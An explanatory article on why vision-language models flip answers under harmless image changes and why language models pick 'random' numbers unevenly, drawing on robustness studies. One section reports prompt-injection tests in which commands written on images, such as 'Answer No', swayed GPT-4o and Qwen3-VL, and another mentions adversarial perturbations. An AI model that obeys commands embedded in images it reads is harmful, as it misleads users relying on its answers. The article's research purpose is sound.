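# Why multimodal models fail on small image changes and other trivial tasks

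## How a vision-language model turns an image into an answer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are commercial examples. Alibaba's Qwen-VL series and LLaVA, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, are open, so outside researchers can study their internals. These models read forms, charts and screenshots, and on some tests of reasoning about images they match human experts.

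The same kind of model can fail at trivial tasks. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a photograph contained two monarch butterflies, and it answered yes. When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, which changed nothing relevant to the question, it answered no. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. Although the instruction called for variation, 78% of 200 replies were 42. Both answers depend on the same last step, which turns scores into words, but only the butterfly answer also depends on the steps that turn a picture into numbers.

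### Resizing and patches

Software resizes the picture before the network receives it. Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 around a component that accepts only 336 × 336 pixel squares, so every picture has to fit that size (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Newer models keep more of the original picture. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the Qwen models have accepted images of varying size since Qwen2-VL, and the number of pieces they divide an image into rises in small steps with its dimensions.

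Image resolution is still limited. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel image, which GPT-5.6 handles as 2,500 pieces at the "high" detail setting. These form a 50 × 50 grid, so each piece represents about 120 × 120 pixels of the original. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels. For Claude models with the standard resolution limit, the system shrinks the page to 924 × 1,307 pixels, then adds a blank strip along the bottom to make the height a multiple of 28.

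Resizing can turn a small shift into a change in the pixel values themselves. If the content of that scan moves two pixels, it moves about 1.7 pixels in the shrunken copy. Pixels cannot move by fractions, so the software blends neighbouring pixels in new proportions, and the shrunken copy of the shifted scan differs slightly from that of the original at every edge and line.

Next, the encoder cuts the picture into square patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). The 14 is the width of a patch in pixels, so the picture is 336 / 14 = 24 patches wide and 24 high, or 576 patches in total.

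When the picture moves two pixels to the left, a person sees the same picture, but every patch changes unless it lies in an area of one flat colour. The leftmost patch in each row, which held pixel columns 1 to 14, now holds what were columns 3 to 16. It keeps twelve of its old columns, in new places, and takes two from the neighbouring patch. The same shift happens in all 576 patches, but those at the right-hand edge have no neighbour to take two columns from. In a cyclic shift, the kind used in the butterfly test, they take the two columns that fell off the left edge. If a camera turns slightly, the two columns show a new sliver of the scene.

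### The visual encoder and the connector

The visual encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers by multiplying the patch's pixel values by a fixed table of weights. A 14 × 14 patch with three colour values per pixel has 588 such values. Each weight belongs to one place within the patch, so if the image shifts, the weight multiplies a different pixel. The encoder then adds a code for the patch's position to each list and runs the lists through many layers, which add information from the other patches to each list.

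*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) traced the problem to the division into patches and the position codes, neither of which simply moves with the image. In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) showed that cyclic shifts of a row of pixels cut into patches of length L can produce L different sets of patches. Only a shift by a multiple of L gives the original set, with the patches moved along. For LLaVA-1.5, that means 14 horizontal and 14 vertical offsets, or 196 possible sets. They also built encoders that position the patch grid according to the image's content, and these gave the same label after every cyclic shift. They tested the encoders on image classification and segmentation, not in vision-language models.

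The patch grid still matters in more recent encoders. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew grids of coloured cells at a constant 512 × 512 pixels and trained a small network, or probe, to recover each cell's colour from the encoder's output alone. They tested the encoders of two open model families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. The probe generally recovered colours less accurately as the cells got smaller, but accuracy peaked where the cells lined up well with the 16-pixel patches. Cells wholly inside a patch were easier to recover than cells that a patch boundary cut through. The cells in the densest grids were only eight pixels wide, so the result bears mainly on fine detail rather than on something as large as a butterfly.

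A connector then converts the encoder's lists into visual tokens, which are lists of the same length as those that represent pieces of text inside the language model. In LLaVA-1.5, the connector is a small two-layer network that handles each patch separately. The connector in Qwen3-VL also merges each 2 × 2 block of lists into a single token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The table below uses the formulas from *VTCBench* (2025) for the Qwen models and from Anthropic's *Vision* for Claude.

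| Model | Width of one patch | Patches per visual token | Visual tokens for an 896 × 896 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 pixels | 1 | 576, after resizing to 336 × 336 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 pixels | 4 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 pixels | 4 | 784 |
| Claude | 28 pixels | 1 | 1,024 |

Merging groups the patches into a second, coarser grid. In Qwen2.5-VL, an image has to shift by a multiple of 28 pixels, not 14, for the same four patches to be merged into one token again. In models that accept images of varying dimensions, changing an image's size can also change the number of tokens. By Anthropic's formula, a 1,000 × 1,000 image uses 1,296 visual tokens, and making it nine pixels wider adds a column of patches and raises the count to 1,332.

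Nearly every shift of a picture changes every patch, but most shifts don't change the answer. The patch grid explains why the network's input is different, but something later in the processing must explain why that difference sometimes changes the answer.

### From scores to an answer

The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence. For the next piece of text it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary, and a formula with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two possible answers, let a be the score for "yes" and b the score for "no". Then

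P(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

The probability of "yes" depends only on the gap a − b. Suppose the scores are 2.1 for "yes" and 2.0 for "no". The probability of "yes" is then 52.5%, and a model that always gives the most likely answer replies "yes". If a shift of the picture lowers the score for "yes" by only 0.2, the probability falls to 47.5% and the answer changes to "no".

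In the butterfly case, Rosenfeld and colleagues tracked the probability over a range of shifts and found large swings, rather than the small movements around one half that a near-tie would produce. A change from 88% "yes" to 12%, for instance, requires the gap to move from +2 to −2, twenty times as far as in the example above. The network must therefore amplify a slight difference in its input somewhere between the patches and the scores.

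*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) scores each option of a multiple-choice question and records the margin, which is the difference in log-probability between the model's choice and the runner-up. With two answers, the margin is the size of the gap a − b. The margin can shrink a lot before the answer changes, so a test that counts only changed answers misses some of the instability.

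The system can choose the most likely option every time, or it can sample, which means drawing an option at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely options. The system divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax. If there are two options and their scores differ by 2, the more likely option has a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes the same as always choosing the most likely option.

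Rosenfeld and colleagues switched sampling off, so chance cannot explain the change from "yes" to "no". Jang and colleagues left sampling on at a temperature of 1 and still got 42 most of the time. Sampling varies the answer only if more than one option has a substantial probability. In related tests, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o how often to give each answer and measured gaps of 3.75 to more than 16 between the scores of the top two options. If the gap is 14 and the instruction is to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, B would appear less than once in a million draws at T = 1. Producing the 70/30 split would require 14 / T = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, a temperature of about 16.5. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, at which B would appear about once in 1,100 draws.

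Users cannot always change the temperature. An error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. With a model like that, an experimenter also has to test the unaltered image several times to tell whether a different answer comes from the change to the image or from random sampling.

### Harmless changes, corruptions and attacks

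A harmless change is one that doesn't alter the right answer for a human viewer, such as shifting the image by a few pixels or adding a thin border. Whether a change is harmless depends on the question as well as the picture. Tilting a photograph by 30 degrees doesn't affect whether it shows an elephant, but it may well affect which way the elephant is climbing. A corruption, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, degrades the picture. People usually cope with corruptions, but they too lose information when the corruption is severe. An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes to make a particular model fail.

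*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally defines these ideas. In its definitions, f(x) is the model's answer to image x, and y is the correct answer. Robustness to corruption is the average probability that f(corrupted x) = y. Robustness to small everyday changes is the average probability that f(changed x) = f(x), so a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after each change gets a perfect score. Adversarial robustness is the model's worst result over all changes below a certain size.

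Studies of vision-language models mostly compare a model's answer on an altered image with its own answer on the original. The flip rate is the share of altered images on which the two answers differ. Image vulnerability is the share of original images for which at least one of the tested changes alters the answer. It is at least as high as the flip rate if every image undergoes the same number of changes, and it grows as a study tries more changes.

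A trivial task here is one that nearly everyone can do without expertise, such as counting a few objects, copying out the colours of a small grid, or saying whether two shapes touch. Naming a number between 1 and 100 also counts, since a hundred people asked to do so would not nearly all name the same one. A task that is trivial for people may still be hard for a network. Anthropic warns users that Claude's counts of objects are approximate, especially when the objects are small and numerous.

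### Earlier work on image classifiers

Researchers knew about this fragility long before vision-language models, from image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, computed changes too faint to notice that made classifiers mislabel pictures they had got right. On handwritten digits, computed changes brought accuracy to zero, while much stronger random noise, which left the images hardly readable, still allowed 51% correct answers. It remained possible that small changes were a problem only when someone searched for harmful ones. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, gave evidence against this. They applied one-pixel shifts and rescalings without such a search, and in some set-ups the top label changed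 almost 30% of the time. They attributed this to layers that keep only every second or third position (the same difficulty as a patch grid) and to training that teaches a network to ignore shifts only in pictures resembling those it has seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich then supplied standard tests: ImageNet-C, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths, and ImageNet-P, with sequences of slightly altered frames. The problem persists in models trained on much more data. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of a photograph by one pixel, as a small turn of the camera would, and checked both the label and the encoder's internal summary of the image. They counted the summary as changed if a search for the most similar picture returned a different one. For DINOv2, a large modern encoder, at least one such shift changed the label for about 7% of images and the summary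 for about 38%. For OpenCLIP, a relative of the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the figures were about 15% and 43%. The summary figures are more relevant to vision-language models, which pass the encoder's numbers to the language model without first reducing them to a label. However, Shifman and Weiss tested a single summary per image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes on 576 separate lists of numbers.

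## How often harmless changes to an image change the answer

The butterfly picture comes from a much larger study by Rosenfeld and colleagues, who made 27 altered versions of each test image. Eight were shifted sideways cyclically by 4 to 16 pixels, and eight had a border of that width added or cut off. One was shrunk to 90% of its size, and two were shrunk and then padded back to full size in black or white. Two were rotated by 30 degrees, and six had red text near the centre. The researchers asked the model the same question about every version and compared each answer with the one for the original.

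The questions came from four public test sets. NaturalBench has 7,600 question-photograph pairs. Each question comes with two photographs for which the correct answers differ, so a model can't do well by ignoring the picture. DocVQA covers scanned documents, TextVQA covers writing that appears in photographs, and SEEDBench covers scenes, positions, counts and more. The open models were LLaVA-1.5, InternVL, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision, and Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 7B, which have 3 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions about a smaller set of 560 images.

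The two measures from the previous section are easy to relate. Suppose a study makes K versions of each of N images, and the answer changes on C of the N × K versions. The flip rate is F = C / (N × K). If V is the image vulnerability, then

F ≤ V ≤ K × F.

V equals F if all K versions of every vulnerable image change the model's answer, and K × F if only one version of each does. On average, K × F / V versions of each vulnerable image change the answer.

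Wani and colleagues later applied nearly the same changes to Qwen3-VL-2B in four runs, each with 3,500 SEEDBench images. The table compares their results with those of Rosenfeld and colleagues for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench.

| Change | Flip rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image vulnerability, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flip rate, Qwen3-VL-2B | Image vulnerability, Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6% | 17% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
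| Border added or cut off | 7% | 17% | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Shrunk to 90% | 8% | 8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Shrunk and padded | 8% | 9% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotated 30 degrees | 8% | 17% | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Instruction or answer written on the image | 9% | 25% | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| All changes | 7% | 36% | 7.9% | 37.6% |

Apart from rotation and text, the results agree closely even though the models and questions were different. The other open models in the earlier study had flip rates of 4% to 9%. LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest image vulnerability, at 23%, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B the highest, at 52%. The lower figure doesn't show that LLaVA-1.5 is the better model, because it shrinks every picture to 336 pixels. A 16-pixel shift of a picture 1,024 pixels wide therefore moves the shrunken copy by only about five pixels. For this reason, Wani and colleagues advise against comparing the exact rates of different model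 families.

How often the answer changes depends on the type of question. On SEEDBench, the answer changed under at least one sideways shift for 31% of counting questions, 31% of questions about text in the image, and 14% of questions about the scene as a whole. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had trouble with tilted text. A 30-degree rotation changed 13% of its answers on DocVQA, which asks about documents, compared with 7% on SEEDBench.

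### Some images are much more vulnerable than others

The flips are concentrated in certain images. Each image is tested with 27 changes, and the overall flip rate is 7%. If each change had an independent 7% chance of altering the answer, whatever the image, about 86% of images (1 − 0.93^27) would be vulnerable to at least one change. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured 36%. For those vulnerable images, the answer changed on an average of about 5 of the 27 versions (27 × 0.07 / 0.36), while for the other 64% it never changed. The sideways shifts show the same pattern. Independent flips at a rate of 6% would make 39% of images vulnerable to at least one of the eight shifts, but the measured figure was 17%.

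Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence and the stability of its answer when the image changes, which is evidence that the vulnerable images tend to be those on which the model was already undecided. The butterfly picture doesn't fit this pattern, because its probabilities swung widely. A rewording of the question, "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?", also changed the answer. This single image shows that an answer can flip without a near-tie, but not how often that happens.

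Different models are also unstable on partly different images. On a scale where 1 means that two models are unstable on exactly the same images and 0 means no relation, the two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0.35, while LLaVA-1.5 and either Qwen model scored only 0.11. An image that is hard to read in general would make most models unstable, so much of the instability must come from how a particular model handles a particular image.

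Changes computed to mislead a model alter its answer far more often than chance ones do. Wani and colleagues searched for such changes, called adversarial perturbations, and altered the answer in more than 79% of attempts while changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The rate was similar whether they confined the perturbation to fine detail or to broad, gradual variations across the picture.

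### Accuracy can stay the same while answers change

Many of the flips turn a wrong answer into a right one. Among 27,944 shifted versions of a set of 3,500 SEEDBench images, Wani and colleagues found 694 where the answer went from right to wrong and 618 where it went from wrong to right. Shifts changed about 6% of all answers, including changes from one wrong option to another, but the net loss was only 76 correct answers, or 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Comparing only the accuracy scores would therefore hide most of the changes.

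The balance between corrected and new mistakes depends on the kind of question. On POPE, a test that asks whether a certain object is in the picture, the Qwen3-VL models said "no" to nearly every question when given a blank image. When a model had wrongly reported an object in the original picture, altering the picture tended to move its answer toward "no", which corrected the mistake. The same tendency also caused mistakes, since rotating or shrinking the image mostly made the model miss objects that were there. Cropping the image or adding text to it more often made the model report objects that weren't there.

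Accuracy is still useful for comparing many kinds of alteration, including some that are not harmless. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). They applied 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven that have only one strength, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects. The main results are averages over the nine models that answered without written reasoning.

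How bad an alteration looks to a person was a poor guide to how much it lowered a model's score. Mild "glass blur", which scrambles pixels over very short distances to imitate a view through frosted glass, lowered scores on MMBench by 8.1 percentage points. Cutting the brightness to a tenth lowered them by 1.6 points on average. A separate breakdown puts the loss from darkening at 4 points for the Qwen models, still below their 7 points for mild glass blur. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. Glass blur even did less harm as it got stronger, with the InternVL models losing 9.8 points at the mildest setting and 7.1 at the strongest.

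To explain this, Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that the models depend heavily on the exact arrangement of pixels within each patch, which glass blur disturbs and darkening leaves alone. They didn't test the hypothesis inside the models. They also report that in 30% of cases on MMBench, the damage did not grow steadily with the strength of the change. That figure probably overstates how often this happens, because a reversal of 0.1 percentage points, or one question out of 869, was enough to count.

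Resampling, which recomputes a picture's pixels on a new grid, caused the largest losses. Every model lost between 26 and 34 points on MMBench when images were upsampled by a factor of 6, the strongest of the three settings. At a factor of 1.5, the Qwen models lost only 2.3 points. Strong elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered scores by around 25 points. Because these changes were so strong, the large losses are weak evidence of how harmless changes affect the models.

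Most mild alterations had little effect on scores. In 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a mild alteration on MMBench, the score fell by no more than one point. The net change in score again understates how many answers changed, since mild alterations turned 1.8% of answers from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. Losses were generally smaller on MMMU-Pro, where the models' scores depend much less on the image. Removing the image lowered scores by 12 points on MMMU-Pro and 47 points on MMBench.

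### Text written on the image

Adding text to a picture is the least harmless of the changes that Rosenfeld and colleagues tried, because the text gives the model something new to read, even though it rarely covers anything important. The six texts were "YES", "NO", and commands to answer "Yes", "No", "Maybe" or "I dont know". The text changed 34% of GPT-4o's answers, and 92% of images were vulnerable, meaning that at least one of the six texts changed the answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12% of answers changed and 41% of images were vulnerable. The open models were less affected, with the share of vulnerable images ranging from 9% for LLaVA-1.5 to 28% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

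GPT-4o's changed answers seem to come more from following the added text than from misreading the pictures. A model that followed only the "Maybe" and "I dont know" commands, and ignored the other four texts, would change its answer on nearly every yes-or-no question and have a flip rate of 33%. It is uncertain whether GPT-4o did exactly this, but the direction of its errors suggests that it followed commands. On questions whose right answer was "yes", its accuracy was 73% with the original pictures, 52% with a command to answer "No" and 81% with a command to answer "Yes". On questions with lettered options, where "Yes" and "No" were not available answers, these commands changed accuracy by at most one point.

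Wani and colleagues tested how much of the effect of adding text to an image comes from the text's meaning. They added either an instruction ("Answer is" followed by an option letter), a random string of about the same length in the same place, or an empty box of the same size. With Qwen3-VL-2B, the flip rates were 19.2% for the instruction, 6.4% for the random string and 4.3% for the empty box. Covering part of the image therefore explains less than a quarter of the effect, and adding meaningless letters raises the rate only slightly. Most of the effect comes from what the text means, so they call the instruction prompt injection, the hiding of commands in material that a model is supposed to treat as data.

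The instructions never named the option the model had already chosen. If its original answer was right, every instruction pointed to a wrong one, and the model gave a wrong answer only 10.7% of the time. If its original answer was wrong, one instruction in three named the right option, and 22% of these instructions led to a right answer. Wani and colleagues see resistance in both numbers, because a model that always followed the instructions would have scored 33% in the second case. But if those right answers came mostly from the instructions that named the right option, the model followed about two thirds of them (22 out of 33), compared with roughly a tenth of the instructions it got when it had been right. Written text seems to override the picture mainly when the model had not understood the picture well to begin with.

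### Changes inside the model when the answer stays the same

A model can give the same answer for the original and altered pictures even if it processes them differently. Wani and colleagues recorded the list of numbers in the language model's last layer for each picture, then measured the distance between the two lists as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated pictures. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the distance was 4% for sideways shifts, 9% for rotation and 78% for instructions written on the image, even though about 80% of those instructions didn't change the answer.

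That last figure is an average over images whose answers changed and images whose answers didn't, and the spread around it is wider than the average itself. The numbers behind it were recorded while the model was writing an answer in its own words, so some of the distance reflects different wording. The figure is also much smaller in other models. An instruction moved the numbers by about 18% of the distance between unrelated pictures in Gemma-3-4B, and by about 21% in Gemma-3-12B. The order of the image changes, from smallest effect to largest, is more consistent across models than the sizes of the effects, with shifts near the bottom and written instructions at or near the top in each model.

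For hundreds of pictures, Rosenfeld and colleagues chose one alteration that changed the network's answer and one that didn't, then measured how much each changed the network's internal values at every layer. On average, the alteration that changed the answer had a larger effect at every layer. Surprisingly, the difference between the two shrank in the last layers, where one would expect it to be greatest because the model is about to give two different answers.

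### Larger models are not reliably more stable

Wani and colleagues compared models of different sizes from three families on SEEDBench and did not find that larger models were more stable, although larger models are usually more accurate.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Flip rate with a written instruction | Image vulnerability, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
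| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

In each family, the smallest model was the least accurate and the most stable. Wani and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-32B, which had an image vulnerability of 54.7%, but they don't rely on that result. The model's accuracy was only 44.1% because the scoring method, which ranks the options by probability instead of reading the model's reply, worked badly for it. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, all three larger Qwen3-VL models were again more vulnerable than the 2B model.

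The measure itself may explain part of this. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B got 33% of its answers right on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. When a model makes so little use of the picture, few of its answers can change because the picture did. That can't explain the Gemma result, because both Gemma models score well above chance and the larger one is much less stable.

Other studies found mixed effects of model size. In the experiments of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model was more stable, with 36% of images vulnerable compared with 52% for the smaller one. Saxena and colleagues found that larger models lost slightly less accuracy on MMBench in all three families where they could compare sizes, but the larger Qwen3-VL models lost more on MMMU-Pro. These trends rest on two or three models per family. Size may help in some families and on some tests, but we can't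 assume that a larger model will be more stable.

### Whether the changes really are harmless

Rotating an image can change the right answer to a question about direction, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate the NaturalBench questions whose answers depend on orientation from the rest. They then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation questions changed much more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the other answers changed as well.

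Rotation also contributes little to the overall figures. Only two of the 27 changes are rotations, and the rates in the first table imply that they produced about 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flips on NaturalBench. Written text produced about 27%, and the remaining two thirds came from shifts, borders and shrinking, which seldom affect the right answer.

Wani and colleagues also tested changes that can't move anything in the picture. On 100 images from GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, blurring changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and moderate JPEG compression changed 7.4%. Motion blur changed 4.3% and noise 2.9%, while shifts in brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8%. The sample is small, but blur and compression changed answers about as often as shifting the image did, even though they don't affect what is on the left or right.

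Besides changing their answers when they shouldn't, models also fail to change them when the right answer changes. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 older models both with changes that keep the right answer, such as blurring and brightening, and with changes that alter it, such as adding a "not" to the question or swapping two side-by-side pictures after asking which shows the animal with longer fur. Most of the changes that did the greatest damage were ones that altered the right answer. A training method that only made models' answers more stable could therefore make them worse at responding to changes that matter.

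Another objection to the cyclic shift is that it leaves a narrow strip of the wrong content at one edge and a visible seam that no camera would produce. The seam doesn't explain the flips, because adding or cutting off a border creates no wrapped strip, yet the first table shows almost the same flip rate and vulnerability for borders as for shifts. LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL also had nearly identical rates for borders and shifts. Shifman and Weiss likewise got their results on image encoders by moving the crop of a photograph, which wraps nothing round the edge.

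### The frontier models of 2026

Most of these models are small or old, so the results may not apply to current frontier models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were leading commercial models in their day, yet they did no better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sideways shifts changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's, with 19% and 17% of images vulnerable. But both models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the pixel-shift test on the frontier models of 2026.

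The closest substitute uses small changes in exposure. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took multi-step physics questions with diagrams and photographs and made 15 versions of each image, each brighter or darker by about half a stop (one full stop doubles or halves the light). At least one version changed the answer on 9.6% of images for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 47.6% and 62.4% for two smaller open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were almost equally accurate on the original images (93.2% and 91.8%), but Claude's answer changed on more than twice as many images.

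These percentages are image vulnerabilities, so a user who sends one slightly darker photograph faces a lower risk. By the inequality given earlier, GPT-5.5's flip rate is between about 0.6% (9.6% / 15) and 9.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8's is between about 1.4% and 21.7%.

Some of the flips may come from random sampling rather than the change in exposure. Jung and colleagues could switch sampling off in the open models, and repeating one complete experiment gave identical results. They had less control over the commercial models, and they compared all 15 answers with a single answer to the original image. If sampling is on and a model is about equally likely to give either of two answers, at least one of 15 further attempts will probably differ from the first, even if the image stays the same. The vulnerabilities of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are therefore best read as upper limits on the effect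 of the exposure change.

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B tended to change their answers on the same images. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 images, and Qwen3-VL-8B also changed its answer on 31 of these. That is 76%, well above the 47.6% expected if the two models' changes were unrelated. Sampling could still be a cause, since a hard question could make one model's answer vary at random and the other's change because of the exposure.

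*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) found that reordering the images in a brain scan changed whether GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a lesion on the left, the right or both sides in 7% to 28% of cases.

Changing the exposure in the physics test had much more effect than changing the brightness in the GQA check, which altered at most 1.8% of answers. Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate in the physics test would be above 3% even if the answer had flipped only once for each vulnerable image. The two tests differ in their models, their questions and the length of the answers. Jung and colleagues let the models write out their reasoning, so a small difference can grow as the text continues. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL-8B described two nearly identical pictures of a robot in the same words until it wrote "a new task" for one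 and "another task" for the other. Both phrases made sense, but the texts then diverged and ended in different predictions of what the robot would do next.

Jung and colleagues found that altering an image mostly changed the model's choice of text at near-ties, where the two likeliest next pieces of text had similar probabilities. The gap between those probabilities was below 0.3 at 93% of the steps where the model chose a different piece, compared with 12% of all other steps. A long answer contains hundreds of such choices, and a near-tie at any of them can change the text that follows, even if the model would have given a one-word answer with high confidence.

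## Why language models do not pick random numbers at random

A request for a random number involves no image, so any bias in the answer can come only from the language model's probabilities or the software that samples from them. Researchers can measure the two separately.

### Equal probabilities and a fair draw

The numbers from 1 to 100 come up equally often only if the model gives each a probability of 1% and the software then draws according to those probabilities. Either step can fail on its own. Suppose the model gives 42 a probability of 1.1% and every other number slightly less than 1%. Software that always picks the most likely option will then produce 42 every time. If the model instead gives 42 a probability of 78%, software that draws according to the probabilities will still produce 42 in 78% of replies.

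Equal probabilities are hard to produce because many models don't choose a whole number in one step. The Qwen3 models write numbers digit by digit. To choose evenly from 1 to 30, such a model has to start with the digit 1 with a probability of 11/30 (for 1 and 10 to 19), with 2 also at 11/30, with 3 at 2/30, and with each digit from 4 to 9 at 1/30. After a 1, it has to give stopping and each of the ten possible next digits a probability of 1/11. A temperature other than 1 changes these probabilities even if the model gets them exactly right. At T = 0.5, the software in effect squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to one, so the share of replies that start with 1 or 2 rises from 73% (22/30) to 96% (242/252).

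To find out which part fails, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probabilities directly instead of counting replies. For a model that writes digit by digit, the probability of answering 17 is

P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stop after "17").

Without the last factor, the calculation would count some replies twice, because 1 and 17 begin with the same digit. Ansari then measured how far the probabilities were from equal using the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make them equal. For the numbers 1 to 30, this distance ranges from 0 to 0.967. The chat version of Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 0.966, with practically all the probability on 17. A common software setting that discards the least likely options, up to 5% of the total probability, added a median of only 0.035 to the distance across the models.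 The unevenness therefore comes almost entirely from the model's probabilities rather than from how a number is drawn from them.

Switching off a single internal unit can change a model's favourite number. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, did this to Qwen3-4B and asked it for numbers from 1 to 40. The share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%, although the software's sampling method stayed the same. They also tested 100 randomly chosen units, none of which raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points. The experiment shows that the network's internal calculations control the choice, but it doesn't show how training gave the model its preference.

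### How much randomness is left

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. If option i has probability p_i, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. A fair draw from 100 numbers has an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. For a draw that is 42 in 78% of cases, the entropy is highest if the other 99 numbers share the remaining 22% equally:

H ≤ −0.78 log₂ 0.78 − 0.22 log₂ 0.22 + 0.22 log₂ 99 ≈ 2.2 bits.

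Such a draw is about as unpredictable as a fair choice among fewer than five numbers. GPT-4o gave only 15 different numbers in its 200 replies, which lowers the limit for those replies to about 1.6 bits.

Jang and colleagues ran the same test on other kinds of random choice, again calling GPT-4o 200 separate times for each. The table also gives the highest entropy that each result allows.

| Request | Most frequent answer | Share of replies | Highest possible entropy | Entropy of a fair draw |
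|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 2.2 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | 3.5 bits | 4.7 bits |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 0.6 bits | 1 bit |

When a model is told not to give its most common answer, it mostly favours another one instead. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, and it never did, but it picked 37 in 52% of replies. When they ruled out 7, it picked 3 in 71% of replies. Its choices of letters were more varied. When they ruled out G, the most common letter was K, which made up only 16% of replies.

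Later models also repeat certain numbers, but to very different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls for a number from 1 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 in 89%. GPT-5.4 came much closer to an even spread. Its most frequent answer, 73, made up only 11% of replies. It gave 59 different numbers, still well below the average of about 87 for 200 fair draws.

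### Describing the odds without following them

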